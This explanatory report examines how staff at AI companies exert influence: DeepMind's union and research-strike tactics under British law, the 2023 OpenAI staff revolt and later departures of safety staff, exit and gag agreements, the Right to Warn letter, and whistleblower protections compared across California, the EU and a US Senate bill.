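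#### A right to refuse

The remaining demand is that each employee have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The organisers told Steinhorn that they particularly want to be able to refuse work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. Google could grant this demand more easily than the others. If three engineers in a team of twenty refuse, managers can move them elsewhere and replace them, but if fifteen refuse, the project stops and the individual right has in effect become a collective veto. When deciding whether to grant the right, Google would have to guess which outcome was more likely.

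Such a right works best when an engineer can tell which work is military. In 2018 an engineer could stay off Project Maven because it was a separate job for one customer. The Pentagon now buys access to Gemini, the same general model Google sells to everyone. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning makes it better for the Pentagon too, without joining a military project.

The Abortion Act 1967, which lets medical staff in Britain refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in abortions, raises a similar problem. Two Glasgow midwives argued that it also let them refuse to supervise and support colleagues who took part, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the right covered only hands-on work. A conscience clause read that narrowly would let an engineer decline to install Gemini on a military network, but the engineer would still have to improve the model that the network used.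 A clause broad enough to cover general research would let almost anyone at DeepMind refuse almost any work, and Google would be very unlikely to accept it.

A narrow right would still be worth having. Workers wouldn't have to choose between their conscience and their job, and a court might enforce the right as part of their contracts. But it would do little to change what Google builds, as with Microsoft's offer to let objectors change projects.

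### Research strikes

DeepMind staff in several countries have considered what the organisers call research strikes. Staff would keep coming to work but avoid anything they expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Because the tactic is aimed at general research, strikers would not need to identify which project is military.

It also targets Google's progress on its models, which the company values highly because it is competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to have the best one. A delay of a few months could lose it customers. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and came from making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth.

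But a research strike would take effect slowly. Dockworkers can stop a port on the first day, whereas Gemini would keep answering questions and earning money while the researchers held back. Research is also unpredictable, so a manager could not easily tell a striker from someone whose experiments had failed. That would protect individuals from punishment, but Google would find it hard to know how much harm the strike was doing, and strikers would find it hard to know whether their colleagues were taking part. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, so staff at other offices could take over some of the work.

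Sofia Liguori, who supported the union before she resigned from DeepMind, described a more conventional strike to Steinhorn. She said that systems like Gemini need continuous maintenance, so a stoppage by the people who maintain them would hurt sooner. It would also affect the public, including hospitals and businesses that use Google's models. Liguori added that the staff were not close to a strike.

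#### Would it be legal?

A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must ballot its members, give the employer notice, and have a trade dispute as the law defines it, which means a dispute mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. If it has no trade dispute, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike and can sue the union for damages.

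In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute was about South Africa rather than the workers' jobs. But Lord Denning suggested that the result might have been different if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts to that country. A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract looks like the BBC case, while a strike for a right to refuse military work looks more like the demand Denning described.

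The unions could not rely on careful wording alone. In a 1982 House of Lords case, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn a different kind of dispute into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write it into workers' contracts. Judges would look for the dispute's main purpose, and the organisers have said publicly that they want to end the military contracts. A union that wanted to strike over the right to refuse would have a stronger legal case if it had pursued that demand for its own sake and had evidence that managers had assigned members to work they objected to.

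Workers who refuse part of their job can also lose all their pay, because an employer does not have to accept partial work. In *Wiluszynski* (1989), a London council officer joined a union boycott of enquiries from councillors and did the rest of his work as usual. The council had warned staff that it would not pay them for partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed him nothing for those weeks. Google could give researchers the same warning, and they would then lose as much pay as if they had done no work.

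If the union organises a lawful strike, employees are now protected against dismissal however long it lasts. Parliament removed the previous 12-week limit, according to the government guide *Trade union requirements*. Researchers who agreed in a chat group, without a union ballot, to hold back their best ideas would generally have no such protection. American colleagues who joined them would also be at risk, because American labour law gives little protection to people who stay at work but refuse some of their duties.

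### Staff who do not want a union

Google says publicly that it respects employees' right to decide whether to join a union and that it prefers to talk to them directly. Employees told Steinhorn that management initially argued that unions were undemocratic. That is a weak argument against holding a ballot, but it was reasonable for Google to say that a vote of union members did not represent the views of all employees.

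Almost everything the public knows about staff who oppose the union comes from Google, whose spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had listened to "those seeking to unionize and those opposed". Nobody has published an estimate of how many there are. The questions that Unite answers for Google staff give some idea of their likely worries, such as whether everyone in a given role would get the same pay, and whether the union would expect people to strike and "lose pay / be unpopular". A researcher whom several companies want to hire may well get more by bargaining alone.

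Others may object to the union's politics. A DeepMind engineer who thinks democracies need good military AI, or who has family in Israel, may not want a union to call for an end to those contracts on their behalf. If recognised, the union would bargain for them even if they did not join, though under British law nobody can force them to join or pay dues. A ballot would show how common these views are among staff, and the organisers might do better in it if they also campaigned on ordinary workplace matters.

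### Organising without recognition

In January 2021 more than 200 Google staff formed the Alphabet Workers Union for workers in the United States and Canada. That was far fewer than they would need to force the company to bargain, according to Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions*. They intended to work as a "minority union", which Michigan Public (2021) describes as one without the power to make an employer negotiate over pay and benefits. Such a union can collect dues, hire staff, publicise complaints and help members who face retaliation.

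This model avoids a fight over who belongs in the bargaining unit. The union admits anyone who works for Alphabet, including contractors, and can campaign on any subject. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Employees Start A Union* (2021) records that one of the union's founding aims was the freedom to decline projects that conflict with its values. Nearly six years later, there is no public sign that Google has granted this freedom, and DeepMind's staff are now asking for something close to it.

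The Alphabet Workers Union's clearest gains have been for contractors. It says that 13 people employed through the staffing company Artech received more than $50,000 in back pay, and that workers at a Google Fiber contractor in Kansas City won bargaining rights. These gains concern pay and formal recognition, the areas where the law helps unions most. In July 2026 the union's members rallied for job protections.

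DeepMind's organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their approach in Britain, where both companies have offices. No recognition campaign has become public at either. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn, secondhand, that Anthropic's staff were unusually devoted to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but that some were interested in organising because they worried about power concentrating inside the company. If staff at several labs did form unions, they would still have to fight their disputes separately, because British law does not allow a union to call a strike in support of workers at another employer.

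## What did the OpenAI staff revolt of 2023 show about employee power?

OpenAI's staff have no recognised union, but in November 2023 they forced out most of the company's board within five days by threatening to leave together. No other collective action at a frontier AI company has won so much so quickly. But the board they defeated was supposed to restrain the company.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work better than people, benefits everyone. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's board controlled this company and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Many employees held a financial stake in the company.

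### Five days in November

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had thought for at least a year that the chief executive, Sam Altman, should go. He testified that he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. Publicly, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Brockman quit that day, as did several senior researchers.

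Microsoft spent Saturday preparing a new subsidiary to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. GeekWire found in documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including the value of the shares staff would have received by staying at OpenAI. Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony reported in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The talks soon collapsed. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

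On Monday, employees including Sutskever signed a letter to the board saying they might move to Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned and the company reinstated both men. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces much of the text. By that evening 747 of the 770 staff had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

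OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### Why the threat was credible

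OpenAI's staff had less reason to worry about their next salary than most people who threaten to resign, because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of the same work there. Nadella had his own reasons for the offer. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's company, xAI.

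The share of staff who signed also mattered. At OpenAI, 97 per cent signed, compared with about 5 per cent of Alphabet's staff for the Maven petition. Signatories said only that they "may choose to resign", which committed nobody, and some would surely have stayed or gone elsewhere. But OpenAI needed its engineers to keep ChatGPT running and its researchers to build the next model, so losing even a third of them would have harmed it badly.

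The threat to join Microsoft gave the board a reason to give in, even though it had no duty to make money. At Microsoft, the staff would have built the same technology under Altman, with no nonprofit board above him. The directors were going to lose control whether they gave in or not, and by giving in they at least kept D'Angelo on the board and got an investigation. A walkout alone might not have moved them. The employees wrote that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and a director who believed that had little reason to fear losing the staff.

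### Why almost everyone signed

Some staff were loyal to Altman from the start. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. The researchers who quit on Friday night left before anyone had publicly offered to replace their shares, so money is a poor explanation for their resignations.

The directors also gave everyone else very little reason to take their side. Neither the board nor Murati told staff that two of Altman's most senior colleagues had supplied much of the evidence against him. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes Toner's complaint that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that her concerns were entirely about management, and she was the first to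 sign the letter. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". That evidence is second-hand, but staff who heard such a story had no detailed account from the board to compare it with.

Staff also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though a few senior people probably accounted for much of it. Microsoft's offer would have reduced the loss, but an imminent cash sale was more certain than a package put together over a weekend. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own shares, which were worth about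 $7 billion by May 2026.

Peer pressure is harder to document. A junior engineer who refused would have been one of only 23 people who did not sign, at a company Altman looked increasingly likely to return to. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him, though she had lost her board seat in the revolt and so had an interest in believing this. The letter did not come only from rank-and-file employees, since Field describes text messages in which Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board.

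Others signed because they feared OpenAI would collapse. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, told the court that she signed because she expected staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care less about safety. Sutskever gave a similar reason for turning against a decision he had helped to make. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to CTech. As in a bank run, each new signature made a collapse more likely and gave the next person a stronger reason to sign.

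This fear probably explains the near-unanimity best. It applied whether employees admired or distrusted Altman, and whether they cared about their shares or the mission. Loyalty explains who started the revolt better than it explains why 97 per cent joined it. The letter is therefore weak evidence that nearly all of OpenAI's staff thought Altman should run the company.

### What the revolt did to oversight

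The law firm WilmerHale finished investigating the dismissal in March 2024. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but too hastily, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the staff did not overturn a safety decision. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

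The summary warrants some caution. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation, and Altman had proposed both of them as directors. OpenAI did not publish a full report. The board's complaint also had more to do with safety than the summary suggests. Toner and McCauley said they could not trust what Altman told them, including about the company's safety checks, and directors cannot oversee those checks properly if they cannot rely on the chief executive's account of them.

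Employees could reply that they had restrained a different kind of unaccountable power, that of the board. Four directors, three of them part-time, had dismissed the head of a 770-person company without consulting its staff or hearing his side. Sutskever, one of the four, later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

Even so, the revolt showed that the nonprofit's legal power to dismiss the chief executive had little practical force if staff and investors both wanted to keep him. Microsoft had no vote on the new board, yet its executives vetted the candidates by text message. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to one candidate, who GeekWire reported was Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business during the Maven protest. OpenAI's staff sided with its largest investor against directors whose job was to put the public first, whereas Galbraith had expected workers to restrain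 the dominant party in an industry.

### The safety staff leave

In July 2023, OpenAI had promised a new team, Superalignment, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving, testifying that he had a new vision that suited a new company better.

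Another team, AGI Readiness, studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for much more powerful AI. OpenAI broke it up in the autumn of 2024. Its head, Miles Brundage, left to work more independently. Campbell, who was also on the team, could have taken another job at the company, but she told the court that she saw no opening to do the work she cared about. By her account, about half of the team left OpenAI.

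Not every departure was a protest. Murati left in September 2024, while OpenAI was planning to become a more conventional for-profit company (Fortune, 2024), but she said she wanted time for her own exploration.

There is no sign that these departures made OpenAI reverse a decision. The safety researchers left in small numbers, over many months, and mostly after the company had made the decisions they objected to. Their demands would also have cost investors money, whereas in 2023 investors and staff wanted the same thing. ChatGPT kept working when a long-term research team closed. The researchers who left had plenty of marketplace bargaining power, and Leike was at Anthropic within weeks, but this helped their careers more than it improved safety at OpenAI.

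#### What shares do to a protest

A mass threat to resign over safety would be harder to organise than the revolt of 2023, partly because so many staff own shares. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in OpenAI shares and thinks that delaying a model by six months would cut the company's value by 10 per cent. By that estimate, joining a successful campaign for the delay would cost the engineer $500,000. In 2023, signing the letter helped to protect the value of staff's shares. An investor would also be much less likely to spend $25 billion on hiring people who wanted to slow down AI development.

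Shares can also encourage protest, because staff who think that a disaster or a lawsuit could ruin the company have a financial reason to want more caution. Those who have already sold some of their shares can more easily afford to resign on principle, though any shares they still hold give them a reason to keep quiet. In October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion worth of shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

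### Former staff and the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control of the business.

Twelve former employees opposed this in April 2025 in a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. They argued that OpenAI had recruited and kept staff by assuring them that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman a person of "low integrity" who had lied to employees about the company's exit agreements. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he and the others knew from experience what OpenAI had told its staff. Later that month, about ten former employees joined Nobel laureates and others in asking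 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to stop the plan.

OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited its discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and Musk and many charities were also pressing for this, so the former staff deserve at most some of the credit. The former staff could no longer withhold their work, but they could give evidence to officials with the power to block the restructuring.

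OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also kept a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, above which any profit would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit instead received about 26 per cent of the company, a share that had fallen to 22.5 per cent by 2026. The cap may never have limited returns much. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, observed in 2019 that it was larger than the value of 90 per cent of public companies. But OpenAI has grown enormously since then, so the nonprofit may have given up a great deal. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the nonprofit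 had not properly assessed what it was getting in return. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that its stake was worth about $200 billion.

Musk asked the court to undo the change. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the new structure remains in place. The foundation's power to remove directors resembles the power the old board used against Altman. If the foundation tried to remove a popular chief executive, the staff could threaten to leave again, and they now have far more money at stake.

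### Staying or resigning

The best argument for staying is that companies make many important decisions in private. A safety researcher who stays can test a model before release, object to a plan while managers can still change it, and tell colleagues what is going on. If the researcher leaves, the replacement may care less about safety. Safety staff who stay can also join a collective threat, and the 2023 revolt succeeded without anyone having to carry out the main threat.

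This argument is weaker for people who have no real influence left. When OpenAI closed Campbell's team, she could have stayed on the payroll, but she lost the work that had let her affect the company's plans. Staying can also make a company look more careful than it is, because managers can point to its safety researchers without listening to them.

People who leave can stop contributing to work they think is dangerous and take their skills to a company they trust more. They can also give evidence, as former OpenAI employees did in 2025, though OpenAI's exit agreements had discouraged departing staff from criticising it. Dario Amodei and several colleagues went further when they left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. But Anthropic also gave OpenAI another strong competitor, so their departure may have increased some of the risks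 that worried them.

Researchers who are ready to resign could first tell managers which decision would make them stay, ideally as a group. The company may still refuse, or try to buy some of them off, as Turner feared Google would, but it would have a reason to reconsider before it lost them. Most of OpenAI's safety researchers left after their teams had lost resources or closed, when the company had much less to gain by changing its mind.

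## What protects AI company staff who speak out about risks?

An AI researcher who publicly warns about a dangerous model takes a bigger risk than one who signs an internal petition. The researcher's contract may forbid criticising the company or revealing its confidential information. Whistleblower law may not help, because it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

### Dangers that break no law

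Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers most staff at American AI companies, bars employers from punishing an employee for telling the authorities about something the employee reasonably believes is illegal. Suppose that in 2024 a company found that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and released it anyway. No American law required the company to test for that ability or to hold back a model that had it, so the section would not have protected an engineer who reported the release as a bad decision.

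This is less of a problem in older industries. Regulators have written detailed safety rules for nuclear power stations, so a serious danger there usually breaks one of them.

AI company staff who speak out can sometimes rely on an existing law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal officials. The commission forbids companies to obstruct reports to it. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so it may not help staff whose company is honest with investors but builds something that endangers other people.

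### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

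Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

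This power could silence people even if OpenAI never used it. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 10 per cent chance that the company would cancel it after a critical interview. The interview then has an expected cost of $200,000, which would keep most people quiet.

Publicity worked unusually fast here because the terms were hard to defend and OpenAI lost no customers by dropping them. Former staff also got a written release, which they could show a court. But the release only freed them to criticize OpenAI. They still had to keep the company's information confidential, so they could not necessarily reveal the test results that had convinced them it was reckless.

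### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have to share very little of it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them accountable. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

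1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with vested benefits such as shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

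The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee of these companies to sign by name. That fits the signatories' claim that staff feared retaliation, though 13 people are too few to show how common the fear was. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased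 transparency on AI risks* (2024).

OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. That October it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained nondisparagement clauses (terms that forbid criticism of the company). It said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns, and later added a similar promise to its safety policy. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

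These steps partly meet the first two principles, but no frontier company is known to have accepted the fourth. The companies can also change their policies at any time, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to resist the fourth principle. Rivals and foreign governments want to copy the companies' models, and publicly describing a security flaw could help someone exploit it. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected in June 2024 that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement. He expected product teams to stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. If he was right, a stronger right to speak in public would leave safety staff with less influence inside the company.

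William Saunders signed the letter after leaving OpenAI. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* (Saunders), he distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. For example, a researcher could reveal that managers had cut a safety test from six weeks to one without helping anyone build the model.

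Some evidence is harder to separate from information that should stay secret. To prove that a model gives useful advice on making a virus, a researcher might have to show the advice. Such evidence should go to a regulator or an expert body that can keep it secret, so this case supports the letter's second principle, on reporting to such bodies, better than its fourth, on going public. Achiam's worry also seems weaker when staff report only to officials, since companies let accountants see their books even though accountants may report fraud to the authorities.

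A 2016 US federal law gives people immunity from trade secret claims when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover an employee who is worried about a model that is dangerous but legal.

### Three laws compared

Lawmakers in California, the European Union and the US Congress have tried to close some of these gaps. Congress has not passed its bill.

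| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Apply to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Who is covered | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
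| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law's safety and transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, and security flaws that could allow theft |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues able to act | The employer or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers or colleagues able to act |
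| Remedy | Lawsuit, fast court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

#### California

California's SB 53 bars AI companies from punishing covered employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to stop them, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. The law applies to companies that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10^26 computing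 operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced developers.

This definition would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves, however many of them died, because each death would be a separate incident. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not protect an engineer who reported that the Pentagon was using a model in a dangerous but legal way.

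But SB 53 also helps staff whom its whistleblower chapter does not cover. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Breaking a promise in the framework is therefore illegal, so an employee outside the safety team who reports it can rely on section 1102.5.

The large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, and tell them each month what the company has done about their report. In court, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

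California keeps reports out of public records, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets and security before passing them to other officials. These rules address much of the companies' concern about secrecy. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) praises the law for protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights, but finds it inadequate. One reason to agree is that the law does not specifically protect someone who goes to a journalist after officials have ignored a report.

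#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers a wider group of people and, in some cases, lets them go public. Since 2 August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They can go to the authorities without telling their employer, and the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025.

Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities have not acted properly within three months, or six in some cases. They may do so immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. People who need to reveal a trade secret to expose a breach are not liable for doing so, and no contract can take these rights away.

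The directive still covers only reports of lawbreaking, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal. Developers of the most capable general models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so failing to test a model can itself break the law.

#### The bill in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, deals most directly with dangers that are not illegal. It would protect workers who report any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Workers would complain to the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from aviation law, and could go to a federal court if they had no final decision after 180 days. A company could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights or go to private arbitration first.

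Double back pay would help a contractor more than a senior researcher. A contractor who lost a year's work at $150,000 would get $300,000 plus interest. A researcher who lost $5 million in unvested shares would have to recover their value as damages, and the bill does not mention shares.

Senators from both parties sponsored the bill, and 22 groups have backed it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

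### A contractor and a skipped test

Suppose an AI company hires a self-employed biologist to help test whether a new model could assist someone making a biological weapon. The biologist comes to believe that the company released the model without running the test.

SB 53 would not protect the biologist in California. Lawmakers removed contractors from its whistleblower protections while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anyone can call the attorney general's hotline, but the company could end the biologist's contract in response without breaking SB 53. Section 1102.5 protects employees, so it would not help a self-employed person either.

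An employee with the same job and suspicion would be much better protected, especially if the company had promised the test in its safety framework, because the employee could then report a broken promise. Without that promise, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger, which is hard to show when nobody has run the test that would have revealed it. A legal duty to test therefore helps whistleblowers, because they can report that the company skipped the test without having to prove what it would have found.

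In Germany or France, the EU rules would cover the biologist, who could report the skipped test to the Commission as a possible breach of the duty to evaluate the model. If the company ended the contract, it would have to prove that the report was not the reason. A biologist working for the same company in California would have trouble using these rights, even if the company sold the model in Europe, because courts in EU countries enforce them.

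The Senate bill would cover the biologist in California too. But unless skipping the test broke a federal law, the biologist would also need to have reasonably believed that there was a substantial and specific danger. Earlier results could help show that the belief was reasonable, for example if the previous model had come close to giving dangerous advice.

### DeepMind's lifetime clauses

In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, publicly criticised the company, which drew attention to its British contracts. She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore a clause that in principle barred her for life from criticising Google. Breese reports that Liguori had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but saw being sued by Google as a different kind of risk.

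Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026). Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the terms to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November after reviewing a contract and interviewing two current employees. Both spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

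A Google executive told British staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. Google also said it had recently removed the ban on criticism after employment from new hires' contracts, and that staff could raise safety concerns internally (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026)). The executive's assurance looks like a response to Liguori and her colleagues. It is less clear that they caused the change for new hires, because Google has not said when that change was made.

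International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) confirms that existing contracts still contain the clause. Staff want Google to remove it from those too. Nobody outside the company knows how many people it binds. In The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, one employee responds to Google's assurance: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may have meant the clause for ordinary commercial disputes, but it can still discourage staff from speaking, much as OpenAI's unused power over equity could. Google could settle the matter by sending each person a written release, as OpenAI did in 2024, and would lose very little by doing so if it does not intend to enforce the clause.

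The changes also do less for current staff. Google's statement concerned former staff, and the new contracts drop only the ban on criticism after employment ends.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already prevents contracts from stopping a worker making a protected disclosure. The disclosure can be about a danger to someone's health or safety as well as a breach of the law, so British staff are better protected than Californians when the risk they report is legal. But the worker has to disclose information, not just an opinion, and must meet stricter conditions to go to the press than to the employer or a regulator. A DeepMind researcher would have a good chance of protection for telling a regulator about an ignored safety test, but probably not for telling a newspaper that military AI is immoral.

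### Have staff used these protections?

Most public warnings came from people who relied for protection on publicity or on having already left the company, not on a law written for AI. In March 2024 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, a problem he had raised internally for months. Within days of his letter becoming public, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee that September that, for long periods, employees could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. After leaving DeepMind, Alex Turner published his account of trying to stop Google's Pentagon deal. There is no public sign that Google has sued him or Liguori.

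Retaliation claims are harder to judge, because the two sides usually disagree about why someone left. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* that Google locked Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, out of its network weeks later. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 and said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

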